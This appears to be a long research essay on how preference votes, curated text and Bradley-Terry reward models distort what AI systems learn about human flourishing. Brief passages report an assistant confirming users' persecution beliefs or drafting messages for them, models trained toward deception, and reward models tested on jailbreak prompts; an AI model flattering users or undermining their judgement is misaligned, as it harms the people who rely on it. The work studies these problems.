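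Popularity was still related to quality, defined as a song's popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the ranking. A visitor to one world would have seen a clear ranking and had no way of knowing that another world had produced a different one. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 people used a similar market in which the experimenters had inverted the songs' real popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real.

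Developers who train on a forum see only one of the ways its voting could have gone. The top answers probably include most of the really good ones. They will also include some decent answers that were helped by being posted early, and developers can't tell the two apart from the final scores.

Voting on comments is more like judging advice than downloading songs is. A 2013 experiment by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied such votes on a real news site that, according to MIT News, worked much like Reddit. Over five months, the experimenters randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an unearned upvote, gave others an unearned downvote, and left the rest alone.

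The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than an untouched comment. These comments ended up with ratings 25 per cent higher on average, and were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high rating. False downvotes led to some further downvotes, but also to upvotes from people correcting them, and over time the effects cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiment, pointed out that this difference would make sense if people on the site were generally inclined to be positive, and asked whether other sites are the same. The upvotes in the Cura data fit his suggestion but can't confirm it.

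An early upvote could raise a comment's final score by attracting more of the people who like to upvote things, or by changing what people think of the comment. The experimenters could partly separate these effects because they could follow the same users from comment to comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little sign that the early upvote changed which kinds of people voted. The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes, so he concludes that at least a significant part of the effect was a change of opinion.

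A boost of that size matters for training labels. In the pair of answers about learning web design that Wang and colleagues used in WorldPM, the preferred answer won by 11 votes to 8. Adding a quarter to a score of 8 makes it 10, so luck in the first few minutes could produce most of such a lead. Votes on programming questions may be less vulnerable, because the false upvotes affected comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not comments about IT, economics, general news or "fun". Nobody has explained this pattern, and the categories did not include advice on how to live. If votes on such advice behave like votes on culture and society, they would be less independent than the votes on code that make up so much of the published training data.

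### Choosing now and approving later

Even a private, independent choice may not show what a person wants on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, mathematically models what happens when a platform tries to make its users happy but can observe only how much they use it.

Their model gives each user an impulsive mind and a reflective mind. The impulsive mind responds to whatever comes next, and if the next item is tempting enough, the user watches it regardless of what the reflective mind prefers. The reflective mind weighs each item against other things the user could be doing. It decides whether to open the app, but after that it decides whether to keep watching only when the next item isn't tempting enough.

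A simplified case shows why this misleads the platform. On reflection, the man from the first section who watches short videos until two in the morning would want to stop after the first one, but he stops only when a video fails to tempt him. If each new video has a probability *p* of tempting him, he will watch 1/(1 − *p*) videos on average, which is two when *p* is 0.5 and ten when *p* is 0.9. A woman repairing her bicycle watches ten short lessons because each is worth her time. The platform records ten videos for both. If it looks for changes that make people watch more, it may find better lessons or more tempting clips, and both will look like improvements.

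Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that more engagement can make users either happier or less happy, depending on which features of the content the platform changed to get it. Even a platform that wants its users to be happy can't tell which has happened by collecting more engagement data. It needs other evidence, such as what users say when asked or whether they stop coming back.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant, mainly by predicting engagement, with the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. Participants also did not prefer the political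 tweets the algorithm chose for them. When the researchers ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but this ranking may have strengthened echo chambers.

For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent to a click is the thumbs-up a user can give a reply. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined such ratings in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's picture of reality, or lead her to make judgements or take actions that weren't really her own. For example, the assistant might confirm someone's belief that others were persecuting her, or write a whole message to a partner for her to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people asked about relationships and how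 to live.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A developer who trained on the ratings would reward some of the replies most likely to weaken a person's own judgement. The finding is a correlation, and it relies on a language model to classify the conversations. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't. Still, unlike most of the other evidence on votes, the finding concerns the kind of question the night-shift nurse might ask.

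### What people say they want from AI

Because behaviour is a doubtful guide to what people want, the alternative is to ask them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people wrote when the PRISM survey asked them to instruct an AI on how to behave. The respondents were English-speaking online workers connected with 75 countries. They answered in their own words, writing about 40 words on average. One of the researchers read all the answers and recorded which values from a list each person asked for.

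Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, followed by friendliness and care (23 per cent), usefulness (22 per cent), politeness (22 per cent) and keeping people safe (21 per cent). The most common objection, from 18 per cent, was to an AI that tries to influence its users or has biases of its own. Many of these people wanted to hear the facts and make their own decisions.

People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources or the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question so that they could make up their own minds, and some wanted facts that others find offensive or unpopular. About 15 per cent mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of those, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. Many answers also had conditions, such as avoiding harsh language unless the user asks for it, and a choice between two replies doesn't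 record these conditions or differences.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then compared what people asked for with what they chose. They read 50 conversations from the same project, in which participants talked to language models and picked between replies. Most of the questions weren't factual. In 12 cases the reply made checkable factual claims, and in 9 of those it contained at least one error. Twice, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes.

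They take this to suggest that training on users' choices could make models less truthful without anybody noticing. It could, but two cases are very little evidence for that. The cases also needn't involve a conflict between what people say and what they want. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, and someone who wants the truth will still pick the wrong answer if she can't see the errors. One participant, who knew a lot about Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, and he could mark it down for that. Another rejected accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. A rating shows which reply seemed better to someone given what they knew, and an untruthful reply can seem better for quite different reasons.

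The survey has a more basic limit as a guide to flourishing, because it asked people how a machine should behave. The researchers recorded no requests for inner harmony, meaning in life, self-respect or a sense of belonging among the 1,500 respondents, though some of them surely want these things. A developer could satisfy every request in the survey and still learn almost nothing about what makes the respondents' lives go well.

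### When votes are good evidence

People's stated preferences are also biased, so they can't simply replace votes. In the music experiment, Salganik and colleagues asked participants whether they knew certain bands, one of which, Peter on Fire, didn't exist. About 14 per cent said they had heard of it and another 2 per cent said they knew it pretty well. People who claim to know a made-up band may also claim to want less television and more serious literature than they really do. The survey about AI has a different weakness. People answering quickly tend to mention whatever they have recently read about or been annoyed by, so truthfulness might have come first partly because false answers from chatbots were in the news. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also warn that people may leave out good qualities they take for granted.

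Stated and revealed preferences can also agree. Across the 48 songs, the average star rating correlated at 0.87 with the chance that a listener would download the song. One would expect them to match here, since a bad choice had almost no consequences and listeners faced little temptation. Still, the result shows that the conflict in Kleinberg's model isn't universal, and that a developer can check for it when both kinds of data exist.

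Votes are also much easier to get. Millions of people have already voted on answers, for free, on subjects that no survey would cover. A difference between vote totals is also much more reliable when it is large. When Glenski and colleagues paired an image from the top 5 per cent of its forum with one from the bottom half, most players preferred the higher-scoring image in nearly 90 per cent of pairs. They had few such pairs, so the exact figure might change in a larger sample. Similarly, in the music experiment, good songs seldom sank to the bottom even when people could see each other's choices. A developer who kept only pairs with very large margins would have far fewer labels, but would remove many of the accidental rankings.

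Glenski and colleagues also suggest that forums stop showing scores that differ too little to mean anything, and partly shuffle the order of posts so that early votes don't decide which posts get seen. Developers can't apply these changes to votes cast years ago, but they could keep a record of who voted for what, where users have agreed to that. Cura, which used this information, predicted individual votes much better than the vote total could.

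Large vote margins are most useful where people mostly want the same thing, such as when one answer is plainly wrong or unreadable. If a nurse asks whether to give up night work and 3,000 people vote for the answer that tells her to, nearly all of those voters may sleep at night themselves. The margin would then reliably show that they would rather she stopped, but not whether stopping would suit her.

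## What positive and curated sources leave out

A collection of text can be more cheerful than the lives it describes, even if nobody has voted on it. Everyday vocabulary leans positive, people choose what to tell others about themselves, and curators pick material because it is uplifting. Each of these influences removes different things, so it helps to look at them separately before asking what reaches a model.

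### How a sample becomes upbeat

In 2015, Peter Dodds and colleagues took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, news and tweets, and asked native speakers to rate how each word made them feel on a nine-point scale from sad to happy. In every collection, happy words outnumbered sad ones. The researchers also reported that a word's happiness had little to do with how often people used it. David Garcia and colleagues objected that the two are related, and that the relationship varies by language. Dodds and colleagues replied that their critics had measured the relationship badly. The dispute matters for training because a model reads common words far more often than rare ones. If the happy words are also the common ones, the text a model reads is more positive than a list counting each word once suggests.

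But the raters judged each word alone. "My wife loved this garden" contains only pleasant words, yet a grieving widower might write it. The positive lean in vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that grief is missing from what people write. The lean would do more harm if combined with a crude filter that counted happy and sad words. Such a filter might keep the widower's sentence and drop the diary of a woman who writes "tired" and "pain" on every page.

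People's decisions about what to publish probably remove much more. A couple posts their wedding photographs but not the argument on the drive home. Someone who buys a book about gratitude usually expects to like it, and a reader who found it only all right has little reason to write a review. Ordinary dissatisfaction goes missing, and so does ambivalence, such as being glad to have had children but sorry about what happened to one's career. Misery is easier to find because people describe it at length on anonymous forums. But even someone who posts good news under their own name and writes about despair under a pseudonym may write nothing about the many days when they felt neither cheerful nor desperate.

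Curators leave things out on purpose. On a forum such as UpliftingNews, one of those Askell and colleagues used, a story about an illness tends to appear when the patient recovers or the neighbours raise money. People who die of the illness are missing, and so are people who live well for decades with a condition that never improves, because their story has no turning point. A man who lives alone, sees few people and likes it that way would be missing too, because his life is good but not uplifting to read about.

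### What Facebook posts reveal about a life

If people publish a favourable selection from their lives, their posts should be a poor guide to how those lives are going. In *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much Facebook posts reveal about their writers' lives. They surveyed 2,644 American adults in full-time work who had written at least 500 words on Facebook and agreed to share their posts. About 70 per cent were women, and the median age was 43. Participants rated how well 15 adjectives described their lives, with five each for happiness ("enjoyable", "comfortable"), meaning ("purposeful", "fulfilling") and psychological richness, the extent to which a life is varied and interesting. Some of the adjectives were negative, such as "sad" and "monotonous".

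Bonner and colleagues then counted how often each person used 73 categories of words, such as those for family or anger, and estimated how much each person wrote about each of 2,000 topics. They trained statistical models on part of the sample and used them to predict the scores of the rest. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

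| Information used | Happiness | Meaning | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, income and education | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.134 |
| Word categories only | 0.270 | 0.291 | 0.184 |
| Word categories and topics | 0.230 | 0.274 | 0.201 |
| All of the above | 0.248 | 0.290 | 0.210 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.291 for meaning, accounts for only about 8 per cent of the differences between people. Text predicted meaning somewhat better than happiness or richness, and the small gap between happiness and richness could be due to chance. Adding text to age, gender, income and education clearly improved the predictions only for richness. For happiness and meaning, those four facts alone worked about as well as analysing everything a person had posted.

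Richness was still the hardest to predict. Bonner and colleagues suggest that Facebook may encourage people to share positive experiences, and that people share complex or ambiguous ones less often. They didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that the five adjectives for richness were less consistent with one another than the other adjectives were, which made the richness score noisier and so harder to predict from anything. The adjectives for meaning also measured almost nothing beyond a general tendency to describe one's life positively, so the apparent advantage of meaning over happiness may have little to do with meaning.

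People who rated their lives as happy wrote more about birthdays, holidays, church, family and graduations. People who wrote more about anxiety, stress and illness tended to rate their lives as less happy (a correlation of −0.15) but richer (0.09). The same was true of people who wrote more about politics and society (−0.09 with happiness, 0.12 with richness) or about lessons and mistakes (−0.08 and 0.12). These correlations are tiny, and the study was exploratory. Still, they suggest that a curator who chose posts resembling those of happy people would drop many of the posts that go with an interesting life.

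Happiness correlated at 0.71 with meaning but at only 0.19 with richness, or how interesting a life is. A picture of flourishing drawn from happy people's posts would probably cover meaningful lives fairly well and miss many interesting ones.

### What preference datasets contain

Unlike Facebook posts, preference pairs are used to train assistants. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 6,501 examples from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of such pairs from Anthropic. They drew up seven categories of human values from philosophy and related fields. Five annotators practised on the same 200 examples until they agreed well, then gave each example one label.

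| Value | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge (for deeper understanding) | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

Some kind of information accounts for about two thirds of the examples, and well-being for about one in seventeen. Obi and colleagues also trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset and on two others, one from OpenAI's WebGPT project and one of answers written by GPT-4. Information made up an even larger share of those two. The classifier was weakest on empathy and well-being, which had few training examples.

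The audit can't show that the people who chose between answers cared more about information than about well-being. In the whole dataset, the classifier found wisdom and knowledge in 33.84 per cent of the preferred answers and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones. For justice and rights, both figures were 1.76 per cent. The labels mostly depend on the request, and both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so they usually get the same label. A request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination counted as information seeking, while a request for the fastest way to lose ten pounds counted as well-being.

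The audit does establish that people who chatted with these assistants mostly asked for facts. Such a dataset gives a reward model many examples of good explanations but fewer of what to say to someone whose marriage is failing. Even so, if the hand-labelled share held for all of the roughly 170,000 pairs, about 10,000 would concern well-being. Obi and colleagues argue that the variety of such examples matters as well as their number, and ten thousand questions about losing weight would teach a model little about grief.

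A later count gives a different impression. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) combined hh-rlhf with three other preference datasets and had a language model list every value each answer expressed. They then selected 15 values and, for each, collected the pairs in which only one answer expressed it. Empathy had the most pairs, with 66,509, followed by creativity and honesty with about 31,000 each.

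The two audits are compatible, because an answer to a question about train times can still be empathetic in manner. The newer labels are also unreliable for empathy, the value that matters most here. When people checked a sample for each value, they confirmed the label 77 per cent of the time on average, but only 38 per cent for empathy. Arora and colleagues think people expect every assistant to be empathetic and notice empathy only when an answer shows more of it than usual.

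Unlike the *Value Imprint* labels, their counts indicate which answers people preferred. The empathetic answer won in 31,157 of the 66,509 pairs, or 47 per cent. The honest answer won in 45 per cent. If the labels are roughly right, these datasets contain a great deal of empathetic language but don't particularly reward it. This is evidence against a simple version of the worry, that people who compare answers keep picking the warmer one.

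### Training for one value at a time

Arora and colleagues used the pairs to find out what else changes when a developer trains a model towards one value. They took eight versions of three openly available models, some only pretrained and some already trained as assistants. For each value, they trained each model to prefer the answer that expressed it, reversing the original label if that answer had been rejected. They also tried instructing the model to express the value, with and without the training.

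The test used 6,360 requests to write about political issues, such as cryptocurrency regulation. Training alone had little effect on models that were already assistants, raising the share of replies that expressed the chosen value from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent. An instruction alone raised it to between 16 and 54 per cent, depending on the model, and combining the two raised it slightly further. Models fresh from pretraining did not follow the instruction alone, but with both training and the instruction they expressed the value in 19 to 27 per cent of replies.

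Models trained and told to express one value also expressed related ones, such as innovation alongside creativity and fairness alongside justice. Assistants steered toward deception instead expressed transparency and accountability, presumably because their earlier safety training had a stronger effect.

The side effects went beyond related values. Arora and colleagues tested the models on prompts designed to draw out human-like behaviour, such as claiming to have had the user's experience. For each of the 15 values, the models on average expressed more empathy and validated the user more than the original models. One assistant showed the most empathy and emotion when aimed at open-mindedness. Models aimed at positive values such as honesty also refused more harmful requests, but those aimed at creativity refused fewer than even those aimed at violence or deception. Scores on tests of mathematics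 and general knowledge hardly changed.

These side effects can't be attributed to the training data alone, because Arora and colleagues measured them in models that had also received the instruction. In the assistants, the instruction seems to have produced most of the change. Still, the experiments show that a developer who asks for one attractive quality is likely to get others with it. More validation might comfort someone who is grieving, but it might also do her a disservice if she is trying to work out whether she was fair to her father and an assistant keeps telling her that her feelings make sense.

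A study of Olmo 3, the open model family described earlier, examined ordinary training instead. The developers had published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage, so researchers in 2026 could track 265 values from pretraining onwards. At each stage, they gave the 7-billion-parameter version 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two values. A language model compared each reply with sample responses and scored it on each value from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for). The value with the higher score won, and the researchers turned the wins and losses into a ranking using the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also common in reward models.

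The ranking changed most when the model learned to imitate good assistant answers and when it then learned from preference pairs. It changed less when the model learned to imitate step-by-step reasoning, and least in the final reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that this last stage had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. Imitating good answers raised cautious values, including sensitivity to trauma and suitability for the user's age. Training on preference pairs lowered those values again and raised others, such as luxury and the pursuit of goals.

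The researchers then tried to predict such changes from the data before training. For a preference pair, they took the difference between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers. When the data gave only an answer to imitate, they compared it with the answer the model would have given anyway. They averaged these differences over the dataset and ranked the values by how far the average pointed towards each one. Across most of the models and datasets they tried, the predicted ranking of changes correlated positively with the real one. One per cent of a dataset gave much the same prediction as all of it. When they removed the half of a dataset that went against the overall trend, the model's values changed more, even though it had fewer examples.

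If the average matters this much, a few hundred frank accounts of bereavement may have little effect in a large, cheerful dataset. But the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive, with good reason. Many of the 265 values vary with how readily the model refuses requests in general, so a method that detected only whether a dataset encourages refusal would seem to predict dozens of values at once. Their method also ranks the changes without predicting their size, and in some cases it failed.

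In one of the failures, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on pairs of answers in which people had chosen the more harmless one, and the model became less safe. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what the model would have written. Positive material could go wrong in the same way. The better of two trite condolences may still be worse than the model's own, and training on the pair could teach the model to be trite.

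*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) adds some support for the idea that values change in groups. Its method sorted 266 values into four clusters, according to how a larger Olmo model represents them. One cluster contains values related to completing tasks, and another contains values related to avoiding harm. If training acts on a few broad clusters, developers will find it hard to make a model more hopeful, for example, without changing the rest of its character.

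Leading models may already lean towards the respectable end of human values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares their value profiles with people's, using a standard psychological list of values that includes achievement, tradition and universalism. The models' profiles cluster together, mostly outside the human range, and overlap with it only at what the paper calls "the socially endorsed extreme rather than the representative human center". The paper suggests that this happens because pretraining text and reward signals both amplify the preferences that people frame most positively. That explanation is a conjecture, and the clustering could also arise if developers deliberately gave their assistants similar, agreeable characters.

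### Adding good examples on purpose

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose programme for AI that supports flourishing was described in the first section, want developers to use more positive material. They argue that safety training teaches a model what to avoid but gives it nothing to aim for, so much of its behaviour could be harmless without doing anyone much good. They compare this with psychology, where researchers concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century and found that they couldn't describe a good life using measures designed to diagnose disorders. A model with a positive aim might also avoid faults such as flattery without its developers having to find and fix each one.

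Laukkonen and colleagues propose giving extra weight in pretraining to prosocial discussion, ethical traditions from many cultures and examples of human flourishing. Developers would generate such text where it is scarce. They would also train filters that now look for toxic language to distinguish between "mere politeness and genuine moral depth". The training text would then reflect people's aspirations as well as the average of the web.

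The *Value Imprint* audit gives this proposal some support. If well-being makes up only 6 per cent of a widely used preference dataset, adding good examples would fill a gap. The average of the web already reflects what people choose to publish, so it isn't neutral, and a developer who adds nothing is accepting that selection.

There is less evidence on what such additions would do. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a 2026 pretraining experiment in which Tice and colleagues varied the amount of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems in their models' training data. The models' behaviour shifted towards the behaviour described in the text. This gives some support to the idea that added pretraining text can change a model's conduct, but a model could become more cooperative without learning anything about what makes a person's life go well.

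Laukkonen and colleagues want to avoid imposing one view of the good life, so they leave the choice of goals to users and insist on pluralism. They warn that without these safeguards, a system might nudge people towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness.

A woman who looks after her husband with dementia may be exhausted, sometimes resent him, and count the hours until the relief carer arrives. She may also love him and not want to be anywhere else. A pluralistic account of flourishing can include her in principle. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Buddhist traditions see flourishing as freedom from craving rather than a stock of positive experiences, and that what helps people flourish in scarcity may differ from what helps them in abundance. But a curator could represent ten traditions by choosing an admirable life from each, and if all those lives ended in wisdom and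 peace, the collection would cover many doctrines but leave out lives like hers.

User authorship helps her more directly, because she can tell the system that she doesn't want to be cheered up or persuaded to move him to a care home. It works best for the things she can put into words. The system has to interpret the rest, and its sense of what her resentment means comes from training data that somebody else chose before she had any say over its goals. If that data is mostly about carers who came to terms with their situation, the system may treat her resentment as a problem to solve, and she can correct it only if she notices.

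Adding uplifting text is safer than filtering out other text. If a developer doubles the weight of uplifting material, the hospice notes and angry diaries remain, but they make up a smaller share of the total. The model can still learn that such lives exist, and the main risk is that it will favour more uplifting ones when nobody specifies. A filter removes the text altogether. The proposal includes both methods, so what it leaves out depends on how developers combine them. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to test the effect of removing particular data and adjust the mixture accordingly. Such tests would reveal the omission only if they included the kinds of people left out, and test-writers who drew on the same exemplary lives would probably omit them again.

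The selection therefore depends heavily on what an annotator accepts as an example of flourishing. An annotator who thinks mainly of pleasure and comfort would quickly reject the woman's diary, while one who thinks of flourishing as the exercise of compassion and courage might rank it first.

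## How one reward model averages people who disagree

Two annotators may disagree about whether the carer's diary describes a good life, but a reward model trained on both their labels still gives the diary one score. The usual way of computing that score can rank an option above an alternative that most people prefer. It can also rank a different option first depending on which options the developer asked the same people to compare.

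### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer *a* has a score *r*(*a*), and the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent. Adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

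Developers fit the scores to preference pairs. Each pair adds −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) to the training loss, and training adjusts the model to minimize the total. If the model scores one answer a point above another, an annotator who agrees adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who disagrees adds 1.31. If 55 people in 100 prefer the first answer, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is 0.20, where the predicted probability that a person prefers that answer is also 55 per cent.

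Giving each answer a single score means assuming that everyone values the answers alike and that people who choose differently do so by chance. If 55% of labels favour the first answer, it could be that every person leans slightly towards it and would choose it 55 times in 100. The same labels could also come from a population in which 55 people in 100 would always choose the first answer and the other 45 never would. In both cases, the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.20.

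*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model as input. The annotator's identity is the obvious case, because developers usually pool labels anonymously. The annotator's mood or reading of the instructions would also count.

### Three lives

Suppose a developer asks people to compare descriptions of a comfortable life, a purposeful life and an eventful life. The shares below are invented, and a later section discusses how many people really want each kind of life.

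| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Comfortable | Purposeful | Eventful |
| 30% | Purposeful | Eventful | Comfortable |
| 15% | Eventful | Purposeful | Comfortable |

A majority of people put the comfortable life first, and it beats each of the others 55 to 45. The purposeful life beats the eventful one 85 to 15. If the developer collects equally many labels on each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.43 for purposeful, 0.14 for comfortable and −0.57 for eventful. The purposeful life gets the highest score, although only 30 per cent of people put it first.

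Three scores can't match all three results, and the compromise that minimises the loss gets one of them the wrong way round:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable against purposeful | 55% | 43% |
| Comfortable against eventful | 55% | 67% |
| Purposeful against eventful | 85% | 73% |

Purposeful beat eventful by a wide margin, so its score must be far above eventful's. Purposeful also scores higher than comfortable, whose score can't be far above eventful's because it won that vote only narrowly.

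Now suppose people's preferences stay the same, but the developer collects only pairs that include the comfortable life, perhaps because the assistant being trained nearly always drafts one answer along those lines and one alternative. The comfortable life now scores highest, at 0.13, and the others score −0.07 each. These scores don't reflect that 85 per cent of people prefer purpose to adventure.

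In this example, the comfortable life takes the lead only when the comparison between the purposeful and eventful lives appears less than a fifth as often as each of the other two comparisons. In a closer contest, a smaller imbalance would change the winner. Leaving out the eventful life would also make the comfortable life win, by 55 to 45, so the choice between comfort and purpose depends on whether the developer offers a third option that few people want most.

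### Why the result is a Borda count

The equal-sampling result follows a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third. Among 100 people with the preferences above, purposeful gets 130 points, comfortable 110 and eventful 60.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds generally. The fitted scores always rank options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option is preferred to the alternatives. When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to an option's score can reduce it, so the number of wins the model predicts for that option must equal the number it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with the most wins over all its rivals must have the highest score, even if it loses to one of them head to head.

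The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any option any score. It doesn't cover the case where the developer collects only pairs that include the comfortable life.

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every rival head to head. The comfortable life is one, but the Borda count does not choose it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the first choice of three of the five people, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback can miss a Condorcet winner in this way. It also shows that the problem disappears when a single set of Bradley-Terry scores describes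 the population's choices.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, who proved that the standard method respects majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many datasets have just one label per pair, but then the majority on each pair is one person. If the developer picked a different person at random for each pair of lives, the comfortable life would win both its comparisons only about 30 per cent of the time, so the method would often follow labels that misrepresent the population. A reward model also generalises across similar pairs, so in practice it is likely to combine many people's labels.

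Real reward models can't score each answer independently either, because they calculate scores from features that answers share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a constructed case in which the score is a weighted sum of such features. Every voter prefers one option to another that is almost identical, but the standard fit ranks them the wrong way round. The example is extreme, and large neural networks are more flexible than a weighted sum, but it shows that a fitted score can contradict a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that in weighted-sum models the fit can violate majority preferences even when every pair appears equally often, so balanced sampling doesn't solve the problem.

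Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards strategic labelling. Supporters of the comfortable life could pretend to like the purposeful life less than the eventful one. If 30 of the 55 did so, the purposeful life would drop to 100 points and the comfortable life would win with 110. If all 55 did, the eventful life, which they like least, would win with 115. Annotators would need to know a lot about one another to do this well, and no experiment here shows that they try.

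### What comparisons leave out

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one life to another. The two populations below both have the rankings in the three-lives example, so they would produce the same labels if people always chose what they preferred. Each cell lists the values of the comfortable, purposeful and eventful lives, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | First population | Second population |
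|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.45 |
| 15% | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.1, 1.0 |
| Average | 0.730, 0.365, 0.240 | 0.395, 0.413, 0.505 |

In the first population, the comfortable life has the highest average value. In the second, most people hardly mind which life they get, but 15 per cent would be miserable without adventure, so the eventful life has the highest average. A reward model trained on equally sampled pairs ranks the purposeful life first for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no learning method can always avoid this kind of error, because however many comparisons a method receives, there is some population for which its scores don't rank the options by their average value.

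One example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This slightly benefits richer students, but poorer students may lose their chance to go to college.

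The logistic curve explains why the poorer students' needs count for so little. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer the other content by 0.6 points, and 20 per cent prefer the grant information by 4 points. On average, the grant information is ahead by 0.32 points. But each comparison records only one choice, however strong the preference, so the other content wins 52 per cent of the time.

Giving strong preferences less weight can also be good. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also find that the standard method ranks options in the same order as their average values if people's departures from the average are independent of one another and follow the same random pattern for every option. Harmless differences in taste may come close to these conditions, but the college example is far from them because one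 group's departures all concern the same piece of information.

Hidden context affects real preference data too. The public hh-rlhf dataset combines pairs of answers that annotators judged for helpfulness with pairs they judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, the one trained on helpfulness 52.4 per cent, and the combined one 25.1 per cent. But the combined model was much better than the harmlessness model at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary requests. The disagreement in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, and it would presumably be harder to spot if it came from two ideas of a good life.

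### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the first population above, the reward model picks a life with an average utility of 0.365 when one with 0.730 is available, a ratio of 2.

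Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows her own Bradley-Terry model, with her utility gap multiplied by a number β. The smaller β is, the more often she picks the answer she values less. This inconsistency gives the developer some information about intensity, because people who are almost indifferent split closer to 50-50 than people who care strongly. Win rates in the previous example lacked this information because people chose without error.

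One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility. Suppose a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1 per cent of the time, a β of about 4.60. Let 5 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at about 0.022. Every answer, including the special one, then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.05 and the others average 0.021. The data looks like coin tosses, and no method can find the special answer except by luck.

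This construction gives a lower limit on distortion for any method that sees one comparison per person, when there are many possible answers:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At a β of 4.60, the limit is about 2.34. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback always achieves it. This method looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting scores.

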